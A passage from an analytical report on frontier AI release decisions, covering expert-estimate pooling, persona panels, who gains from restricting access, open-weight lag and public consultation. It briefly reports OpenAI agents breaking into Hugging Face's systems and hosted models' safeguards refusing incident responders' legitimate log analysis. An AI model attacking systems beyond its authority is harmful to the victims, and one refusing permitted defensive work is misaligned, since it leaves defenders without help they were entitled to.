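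The choice of method can change the decision. In the earlier example of a model that finds software flaws, the threshold for publishing the weights was 10%. A developer using the arithmetic mean would withhold the weights, while one using either of the other methods would publish them. All three figures are far below the 57% threshold for hosted access, so the choice of method doesn't affect that decision.

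The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts has the correct probability and the decision-maker has no idea which. It suits experts who disagree about how the world works, as the two groups in the pilot did. The geometric mean of the odds suits experts who all read the same evidence with some error, and whose odds are as likely to be too high by some factor as too low. With this method, if all three experts update on the same new test result in the same way, pooling before or after the update gives the same answer. The median suits cases where an extreme estimate is probably a mistake.

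Changing one expert's answer shows what each assumption costs:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5.8% | 5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 14.4% | 5% |

An expert who is extremely sure that nothing will go wrong barely changes the arithmetic mean but sharply lowers the geometric mean, which would fall to zero if the expert answered exactly zero. The median does not change even when one expert becomes nearly certain of disaster. Performance weights can matter as much as the choice of average. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, in the order of the first row, give a weighted mean of 5.1%, and reversing them gives 19.6%.

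The report to the decision-maker should give the pooled probability of severe harm with the estimates behind it, such as "12%, from estimates of 1%, 5% and 30%", and include each expert's own range and reasons. The pooled figure alone would hide how uncertain each expert is, and that one of the three thinks severe harm is 30 times as likely as another does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a large continuing survey about AI, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

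The spread in the estimates also shows what to investigate next. If the third expert said 30% after seeing attackers get around a safeguard the others think is sound, testing the safeguard would be more useful than any method of averaging.

### A panel of language-model personas

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as the experts. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Oracle's Gambit* to get numbers for a game about when to release a model. They ran five personas on OpenAI's GPT-5.1: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona was given the same benchmark results and developers' reports, and estimated the probability that one attempt at a given step of attack or defence would succeed within one round of the game, or one week.

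The panel rated five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its average estimates for the last two appear below, with the standard deviation between personas in percentage points:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 22% ± 4 | 31% ± 6 |
| Writing an exploit | 14% ± 4 | 26% ± 8 |
| Turning a published patch into an exploit | 17% ± 2 | 29% ± 6 |
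| Writing a patch | 24% ± 6 | 31% ± 6 |
| Testing a patch | 29% ± 6 | 37% ± 7 |

The estimate for writing an exploit nearly doubled between the two models, while the estimate for writing a patch rose by less than a third. If the estimates are right, the newer model helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than its predecessor did.

The small spreads make the estimates look firmer than they are. Five personas on one model share its training data and blind spots, and telling the model to be a compliance officer doesn't give it a compliance officer's experience. Lorenz and Fritz, who designed the method, measured the effect in a study of ransomware. Personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of one another's views. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards.

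Averaging experts' estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of each pair of *n* experts have a correlation of *r*, averaging all *n* estimates is about as accurate as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With five personas and an assumed correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 experts. Landolt and colleagues used the spreads to check how robust their game's answer was, so the check allows for disagreement between personas but not for an error that all five share.

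Some evidence still supports the method. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three security benchmarks. Predictions from the two leading models they used were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. But the personas' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Nobody can look up the true probability that a criminal group succeeds with a new model, so accurate predictions of benchmark scores support the method only indirectly.

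The same limit applies to general forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several AI systems about as accurate as superforecasters on questions whose answers later become known. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in human forecasting, but its objection is fair.

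A direct comparison of human and simulated experts gives more reason for caution. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the same ransomware questions to nine human experts and to simulated ones. The simulated experts closely followed the humans on probabilities, but they often gave lower estimates for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Simulated panels are better suited to finding which estimates matter most, so that human experts can focus on those. Anyone who uses such a panel should run it on several different models and report the first-round spread.

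### Correcting a forecast with a track record

Human experts share errors too. In late 2025, the median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best AI score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a single result like this could be luck.

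Earlier results support the same conclusion, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that have been resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. The evidence file should therefore include a trend line, and a panel that departs from it should explain why.

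A decision-maker can also use a track record to correct a forecast. In an invented example, a panel gives a 20% probability that a model will gain some dangerous ability within a year. Of ten earlier forecasts of about 20% by similar panels, five came true. If the decision-maker gives the panel's figure the same weight as ten past cases, it counts as two cases in ten, and the corrected probability is (2 + 5)/20, or 35%. A longer record with the same proportion coming true would justify a larger correction.

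That correction applies to forecasts of what models can do, not to forecasts of harm. In the biology trial, far fewer novices succeeded with AI than forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median virologist predicted a success rate of 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. So a decision-maker may need to raise the estimated probability that a model will pass a test and lower the estimate of how much a model that passes will help a novice.

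Conditional forecasts need particular care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

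The experts' numbers therefore seemed to imply a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. The comparison is loose because the two panels had different members and used slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Still, it suggests that passing the test alarmed people less than the first panel had expected. Once a condition comes true, the organiser should ask the experts again before using their old answer.

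## Working out which groups gain and which are harmed

A decision-maker needs a separate estimate for each affected group under each option the developer is considering, because a forecast that a release has a 12% chance of causing severe harm does not show who would be harmed.

### A table of affected groups

The table below is a starting list for a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

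| Group | Substitutes | Likely effect of wider access | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals | Stolen weights, accounts bought through intermediaries, foreign models | Small gain if they would soon have a substitute anyway | How soon they could have one |
| Opportunistic attackers with little skill or money | Few | Large gain, because they could do little before | How many would try, and how many the safeguards would put off |
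| Large defenders, such as cloud companies and major banks | Their own experts, other developers' models | They find and fix flaws sooner | How quickly their findings become installed fixes |
| Small defenders, such as clinics and volunteer programmers | Cheaper models, if they have the staff and hardware | Better tools, but also more attacks | Whether they can use the model before attackers do |
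| Ordinary users | Other chatbots and software | Cheaper or better services | How often safeguards refuse honest requests |
| People harmed without using the model, such as a hospital's patients | None of their own | More attacks on services they rely on, or better protection of those services | Who protects them, and who would compensate them |
| People shut out by nationality, price or eligibility | Domestic or open-weight models, which may be weaker | A gain only if the wider access extends to them | Which rule excludes them, and whether it reduces any risk |

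The same person can appear in several rows, as when a nurse uses a chatbot at home and her hospital stores her medical records. The analyst should count each effect once, in the row of whoever it ultimately affects. If a cloud company's fix protects a clinic, part of the benefit belongs in the clinic's row.

Each entry should also include the number of people affected and the effect on each of them, because neither may be clear from a total. A loss of 20 units could mean that one clinic closes, or that thousands of people spend an afternoon changing passwords.

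People who never use the model are the easiest to overlook. They leave no usage data, and they may never learn that a model contributed to what happened to them.

### Whom a restriction delays

Developers often restrict a model to give defenders time to prepare. Whether this works depends on how long the restriction delays each group. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model's weights, train a copy on its outputs or use a comparable foreign model. A defender with little money often can't do any of these, so a restriction may delay the defender longer than the attacker.

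Commey treats the time until a group has an adequate substitute as random. A group that lacks a substitute finds one at a rate of λ per year. The probability that it has one within *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), and its average wait is 1/λ years. In the illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The attackers wait 1.05 years on average and have a 61% chance of a substitute within a year, while the defenders wait 1.43 years and have a 50% chance. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and foreign releases, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

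In the simplest version, releasing the model gives it to everyone at once. At time *t*, release therefore adds only the capability that a group would otherwise still lack. If *q* is how useful the model is to the group, this added capability is *q* multiplied by the probability that the group has no substitute yet, or *q*·exp(−λ*t*).

A restriction therefore delays each group by 1/λ years on average, so it delays defenders more than attackers whenever the attackers' rate is higher. The same condition applies if access now is worth more than access later. With a discount rate of ρ, permanent access from today is worth 1/ρ years, and access that starts when a substitute becomes available is worth λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). Each group loses the difference, 1/(λ + ρ), which is larger for the group with the lower rate. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers lose about 0.77 discounted years of access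 and defenders lose about 0.95.

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release also adds more capability for the slower group at every date. Commey gives two counterexamples to the idea that release always favours defenders, both measured after one year:

| | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Usefulness to attackers | Usefulness to defenders | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
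|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| The model is far more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the top row, most defenders would have had a substitute within the year anyway, so release adds about 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. In the bottom row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast, but the model is so useful to them that they still gain slightly more than defenders. After 13 months instead of 12, defenders gain slightly more, with release adding about 0.58 for them and 0.57 for attackers. A decision-maker should therefore choose the date before doing the calculation, and check whether a slightly different date would change the answer.

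### Why a longer delay for defenders does not settle the matter

Even where a restriction hinders defenders more than sophisticated attackers, releasing the model may still do more harm than good. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so release gives them nearly its full usefulness. The same capability can also matter more in an attacker's hands than a defender's, since one successful attack can do more damage than one patch prevents. Publishing the weights may also cause lasting losses.

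In Commey's baseline, where usefulness is 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, release adds about 0.43 units of capability for sophisticated attackers after a year and 0.47 for defenders. If it also adds 0.5 for opportunistic attackers, and a unit of capability does as much harm in an attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's, the harm is 0.93 and the benefit 0.47, before counting anything irreversible. To offset that harm, defenders would have to prevent about twice as much harm with each unit as attackers cause.

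The argument for release is stronger when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because restricting the model would take a tool away from defenders without reducing the state's capability. Restriction is then justified only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting loss to outweigh what defenders give up. Commey compared four release policies under many combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best under some of them.

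Commey's formulas also leave out some of the inequality they are meant to expose. He treats a group as either having an adequate substitute or not, and in his baseline he assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. But the Chinese company Moonshot, which published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Commey accounts for delays between publication and use in an extension. There, an immediate release with safeguards is better than a period of early access for selected defenders, but only if defenders start using the weights before attackers do.

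Commey's model uses assumed rates because nobody has measured them. He lists six quantities that still need to be estimated, including how long each side takes to get a substitute and how many attackers would act only after a public release. The assumed rates are mainly useful for showing which facts a developer would have to establish before claiming that a restriction gains time.

### How soon substitutes arrive

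The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has measured something close to when substitutes arrive. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matches open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones for security experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight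 models are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Price matters too, especially for opportunistic attackers. At advertised rates, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the cheapest model was clearly weaker on the 32-step range, and these prices exclude the attacker's labour and the attack's other costs.

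The estimate rests on only two recent open-weight models and, for the longer attacks, on a small number of ranges with no active defenders. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It tested only cyber skills, and the lag in cybersecurity can't be used to estimate the lag in biology. AISI also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability that it saw in April 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models.

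Later tests produced mixed results. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, about four months behind leading US systems. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 longer attack scenarios, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. The size of the lag depends on the task, so a decision-maker needs the figure for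 the ability that makes the model dangerous.

A group's waiting time can also differ from the gap between release dates. Suppose sophisticated attackers wait six months on average for a usable substitute and small clinics wait two years, the rates in Commey's second counterexample. After six months, 63% of the attackers would have one, but only 22% of the clinics. AISI's figures do not cover theft, hardware or staff, so they cannot show whether these waits are realistic. Commey also assumes that the groups find their substitutes independently, whereas an open-weight release reaches every group on the same day. His formula is therefore only a rough guide when most substitutes come from a few large releases.

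### When safeguards refuse the defender

A group can have formal access to a model and still be unable to use it when it matters. After the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

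Hugging Face's staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials mentioned in the log outside the company. The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards. Opponents of restriction can fairly cite this as a case where controls on hosted models hindered the defenders but not the attacker.

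This is still only one case. Nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with an unblocked hosted model on the same job, or counted how often safeguards block incident responders. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. A company with AI engineers and spare processors can follow that advice much more easily than a clinic can.

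Commey suggests two arrangements that would keep the safeguards in place for everyone else. Operators of critical systems could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked, with detailed logs and a review afterwards. Small organisations would probably need a government agency or a security firm to run either arrangement for them.

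Other defenders have done well with open-weight models. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, describes how the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Some defenders therefore already depend on the substitutes that, in AISI's analysis, shorten defenders' preparation time. The table should record both effects.

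### Organisations outside the gate

Selective access can protect the chosen organisations while leaving others relatively worse off. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the first firms in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview, with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer to fix reported flaws.

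Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, although the number exploited did not change. Mosk interprets this to mean that defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. But the share would fall by more than half automatically if the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled and the number exploited stayed the same. The result is good evidence that disclosure did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks.

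The programme also affected independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws in companies' software and did not have the model. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some of the benefit therefore reached firms outside the programme, because these researchers turned to software the model had not searched.

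The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the fixes. Still, he concludes that restricted release creates an imbalance in software security between countries. The excluded firms include Huawei and Lenovo, which sell worldwide, so customers in countries that Anthropic does not exclude are also exposed.

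Eligibility can also depend on timing or on a government's decision. In April 2026, several US banks had Mythos while European banks were still waiting for it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied with the US directive of June 2026 by cutting off all customers, so both Americans and foreigners lost access to the two models. Yet some of the roughly 200 organisations Anthropic had selected earlier kept the older preview. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access.

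*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defences, and that price, infrastructure or another state's export decision can cut its defenders off. These causes need different remedies, since a subsidy helps a clinic that can't afford the model but not one in a barred country. Kembery and colleagues recommend that governments consider how to help people who lose access, or who are left worse off by an access decision that benefits others. Someone must write down who these people are before governments can do this.

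### Weighting one group's losses against another's gains

Once the table has numbers in it, the decision-maker has to compare gains and losses across groups. In an invented example, the choice is between opening a model to the public and first giving selected defenders a period of exclusive use, called a defender-first window. With public access, large firms gain 60 units, but small organisations lose 20 because attackers reach them before they have updated their software. With the window, large firms gain 25 and small organisations gain 5.

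| Option | Large firms | Small organisations | Plain sum | Sum with small organisations weighted at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | +60 | −20 | 40 | 20 |
| Defender-first window | +25 | +5 | 30 | 35 |

Public access has the higher total when all groups count equally. An equity weight is a number that the decision-maker multiplies one group's gains and losses by before adding them to those of other groups. If *w* is the weight on small organisations, public access scores 60 − 20*w* and the window scores 25 + 5*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 1.4, and the window scores higher when *w* is above that.

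One reason for such a weight is that money is worth more to those who have less of it. A common formula divides the resources of the better-off group by those of the worse-off group and raises the result to a power, ε, which expresses how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If small organisations have half the resources of large ones, an ε of 1 gives a weight of 2, and an ε of 0.5 gives about 1.41, just enough to favour the window. This reason applies when the units are money, but if they already measure how much better or worse people's lives go, the weight would count the difference twice.

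Another reason applies even then. Philosophers call it prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to represent this is to take the square root of each group's final level of well-being before adding. Suppose large firms start at 200 and small organisations at 50. Public access leaves them at 260 and 30, and the square roots add up to 21.6. The window leaves them at 225 and 55, which gives 22.4, so the window is better. If small organisations had also started at 200, public access would be better, by 29.5 to 29.3. Priority therefore depends on how badly off a group is, and a small organisation may be rich.

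Small organisations might also object to public access for a reason that no weighting of gains and losses captures. It would leave them worse off than if the model had never existed, so that others could gain. Their complaint is stronger than the one large firms could make about the window, even though large firms would be 35 units worse off under the window than under public access, and small organisations only 25 units worse off under public access than under the window. Large firms gain under both options, while small organisations would bear a loss under public access and get nothing in return.

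That complaint can't be enough on its own to block public access, because almost every useful technology puts some risk on people who don't use it. It is still a reason to consult or compensate the people put at risk, even if public access does more good than harm overall.

### The case against equity weights

Critics of equity weights argue that they waste benefits that could be shared. Public access produces 10 more units in total than the window. If large firms paid small organisations compensation worth 30 units, large firms would keep 30 and small organisations would end up with 10, so both would do better than under the window. On this argument, the developer should choose the option with the larger total and leave fairness to taxes, subsidies or compensation.

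The argument for compensation works only if someone makes the payment. If no one can collect 30 units from large firms and get them to the right clinics, small organisations lose 20 units. Money also can't make up for some losses, such as the death of a patient during an attack on a hospital. A developer that relies on compensation should therefore include the payment in the plan, and name who will pay it, before counting it in the table.

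Weights are also easy to abuse. Someone who prefers the window can choose 1.5, and someone who prefers public access can choose 1.3. But using the plain sum is also a judgement about whose losses matter, because it gives everyone a weight of 1. The decision-maker can limit this abuse by settling the weight before seeing the estimates, and by publishing the unweighted figures along with the weight at which the answer changes. Readers who disagree with the weight can then check whether their own would change the decision.

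A more practical objection is that groups are crude stand-ins for people. "Small organisations" includes investment firms as well as free clinics, and gains to large firms may reach poor customers. The analyst can split rows and trace benefits further. Suppose 10 of the large firms' 60 units reach small organisations through safer shared software. The entries for public access become +50 and −10, and the weight above which the window scores higher rises from 1.4 to about 1.67. Someone who had settled on a weight of 1.5 would then choose public access instead of the window.

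## Asking affected groups what they would accept

A table of gains and losses can show that a release would help large firms and harm small clinics, but not whether the clinics would accept that harm, or on what terms. The people affected are best placed to answer that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that leading developers decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by setting limits on what a model can do, and that methods for judging the overall risk remain underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for public consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

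### Separating facts from values

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves questions of both fact and value. Tests and expert estimates can address how likely the model is to help someone break into a hospital's network. But security experts have no special authority to decide how much extra risk patients should bear so that software firms can work faster, because that is a question of value. The same is true of how gains and losses should be shared, and whether it would be worse to release too much or restrict too much.

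Some people might answer "no" to the combined question because they think the danger is large, and others because they object to bearing even a small one. New test results could change the minds of the first group but not the second. Kembery and colleagues therefore suggest that participants in international discussions of access try to identify which disagreements are empirical and which are about values.

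Affected groups can contribute facts as well as values. A clinic's IT manager, for example, knows how long the clinic takes to install an update, which the developer can only guess. Experts also disagree about values. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how to set the levels of risk or capability at which a developer must take additional measures. They generally agreed that such thresholds need a justification, but disagreed about what it should be.

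### From the harm to the people

It is better for a developer to start with a possible harm and trace who it would affect than to start with its own contacts, because then it will mostly consult customers. If attackers use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, they harm the security team, then nurses who lose access to records, then patients whose operations are cancelled, and perhaps a neighbouring hospital that has to take those patients in. The developer can stop looking when adding another group would be unlikely to change the decision. It should then repeat the process for the harm of refusing access, because this will identify different people.

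Next, someone has to speak for each group. The hospital's security manager can describe the extra work an attack would cause but can't say what risk patients would accept. A patients' association is a better choice if its members can replace its leaders and it discloses who funds it. Asking some patients directly is still worthwhile, because people who run associations tend to know and care more about an issue than their members do.

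People also need enough information to give a considered answer. A short briefing should set out the real options, their probable effects on the group, how uncertain the estimates are, and the best arguments on each side. Someone other than the developer should check it. The organiser can then ask the value questions, leaving room for concerns that nobody anticipated. The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that designs ways for the public to shape technology, organised assemblies with OpenAI. Many participants worried more about losing skills and autonomy than about safety (Aaronson, 2025, *Talking to a Brick Wall*).

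Finally, the decision-maker should publish what difference the answers made. The simplest way is to write down the provisional choice before the consultation and the final choice after it, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each main request. If the two choices are the same, the reasons show whether anyone considered the answers.

### Choosing a method

No single method is cheap, fast, representative and confidential. The ratings below are rough and depend on how well the organiser runs the exercise.

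| Method | Cost | Speed | Representativeness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call for comment | Low for the organiser, but respondents bear much of the work | Weeks | Poor, because respondents select themselves | None |
| Interviews | Moderate | Days to weeks | Limited, but they can reach people who would never answer a call | Good, if the few people involved sign agreements |
| Representative survey | Moderate | Days to weeks | Good with a sound sample, though answers may be hasty | Fair, if the questions describe a hypothetical model |
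| Deliberative panel, in which a sample of the public studies and discusses an issue | High | Months | Good, if the people invited actually attend | Poor, because many people see detailed material |
| Standing advisory group | A regular yearly cost | Days, once it exists | Limited, and members may grow close to the developer | Good |

Democracy Technologies reports that holding panels online costs significantly less than holding them in person, though some experts believe that people deliberate better face to face.

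Time limits consultation as much as budget does. A developer with two weeks before a launch can't convene a panel, but it can consult an existing advisory group and interview a few people from groups the advisers don't represent. It can survey the wider public months earlier, because people's views on sharing risks don't depend on the details of one model.

### Who answered NTIA's call

NTIA's 2024 inquiry into open weights shows who responds to an open call for comments. The agency published its questions in February and says it received 332 written comments. Aaronson removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 by type of sender. Individuals sent 241 (74%), and the rest came from 30 firms, 25 research groups, 17 non-profits, 9 trade associations and 4 others.

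The large share of individuals makes the call look more representative than it was. Most people who gave their names had a direct stake in the subject, and very few wrote as consumers. About a third of the individuals were anonymous, so nobody can tell whom they represented. NTIA asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most people answered only one or two. The call was open for about five weeks. Aaronson found that the head of NTIA had publicised it in speeches at two Washington policy organisations, one only six days before the deadline, but found no evidence of wider outreach.

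Organised groups are much better equipped to respond to public consultations. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* describes a joint letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had hosted the speech announcing the inquiry. The Open Source Initiative joined that letter and also sent its own. The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of how many people hold a view, though there is nothing improper about a group doing this.

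Most commenters supported open models, but in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people for the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, 23% supported making powerful models open, 47% were opposed and 30% didn't know. The poll doesn't establish what the public wanted either, because it mixed facts with values. Respondents were told that opponents feared biological weapons, but not how likely such weapons were. Still, the difference between the comments and the poll is a good reason not to treat comments as votes.

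Aaronson's main complaint is that NTIA did not explain what it had learned from the public. Its final report barely referred to the comments, and her attempts to interview the staff failed. She concludes that the agency informed and consulted people but did little to involve them in the decision. However, NTIA did not entirely ignore the comments. In the speech just before the deadline, the head of NTIA said the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the final report, cites comments from Uber, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Mozilla, Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University. These are all organisations, so individuals who commented could not tell from that chapter whether anyone had read what they wrote.

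### The break-even question

Asking people for an exact equity weight is unlikely to work. Few have thought about whether a clinic's losses should count 1.3 or 1.8 times as much as a bank's gains, and any number they gave would probably change the next day. The decision-maker rarely needs an exact number. In the earlier choice between public access and a defender-first window, they only need to know whether the weight on small organisations is above or below 1.4.

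Compared with the window, public access gives large firms 35 more units and small organisations 25 fewer, a ratio of 1.4. If each unit stands for 100 working days, the organiser can ask, "Opening the model now would save large firms 3,500 working days and lose small organisations 2,500. Should the developer do it?" Anyone who says no gives a small organisation's working day more than 1.4 times the weight of a large firm's, and the organiser doesn't have to explain weights to learn this. The answer already includes any belief that a lost day hurts a small clinic more, so the analyst should not apply a further weight for that reason.

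The break-even value may be uncertain. In the earlier example, it rose to about 1.67 if some of the large firms' gains reached small organisations through safer shared software. To cover that possibility, the organiser can ask a second question, in which large firms gain 2,500 days and small organisations lose 1,500. Suppose 30% of respondents would open the model in both cases, 55% in neither, and 15% only in the second. The dispute about shared software would then change the answers of only 15% of respondents, and a majority would prefer the window in both cases.

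The same method works for deciding which error is worse. Suppose the pooled probability of severe harm is 12%, as in the earlier example of three experts. Release has the lower expected loss only if over-release is less than 88/12, or about 7.3, times as bad as over-restriction. If the pooled estimate is 5.8% instead, the break-even ratio is about 16. People who think over-release is three times as bad would favour release under either estimate, and those who think it is 30 times as bad would favour withholding. The choice of pooling method matters only for people whose ratio falls between about 7.3 and 16.

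*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that included similar questions about the risk of catastrophe. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. The survey also found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but this result is less useful because the question did not include what people would have to give up for that level of safety.

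A developer still can't adopt 1% as its limit for a single release, because the respondents were judging advanced AI as a whole, and some may have doubted that it would solve climate change. Noetel also uses the results to argue for stronger regulation. But a developer could copy the format of the questions, replacing catastrophe with a month of cancelled operations and the ten-year delay with a six-week one.

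Break-even questions have limits. Some people will refuse to trade a patient's safety for any amount of a firm's profit, and the organiser should record that refusal instead of pressing for a number. Others will give whichever answer helps them, so it is useful to ask people with no direct stake the same question and report their answers separately.

### Public-input exercises since 2022

Early exercises mostly concerned how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) introduces a method for training a language model on principles chosen by members of the public. Anthropic tried this with a group of Americans, and according to Aaronson, the resulting model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles and just as capable. Meta and Stanford University held a forum on generative AI, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues published the results in *Meta Community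 Forum Results Analysis* (2024).

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains more clearly than most what a company did with people's answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

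The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the rules, which may differ from what OpenAI meant by them. Participants never saw the final changes, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views. They also judged each difference between replies separately, without weighing one principle against another. Rankings like these can't show how much risk people would accept in exchange for a benefit.

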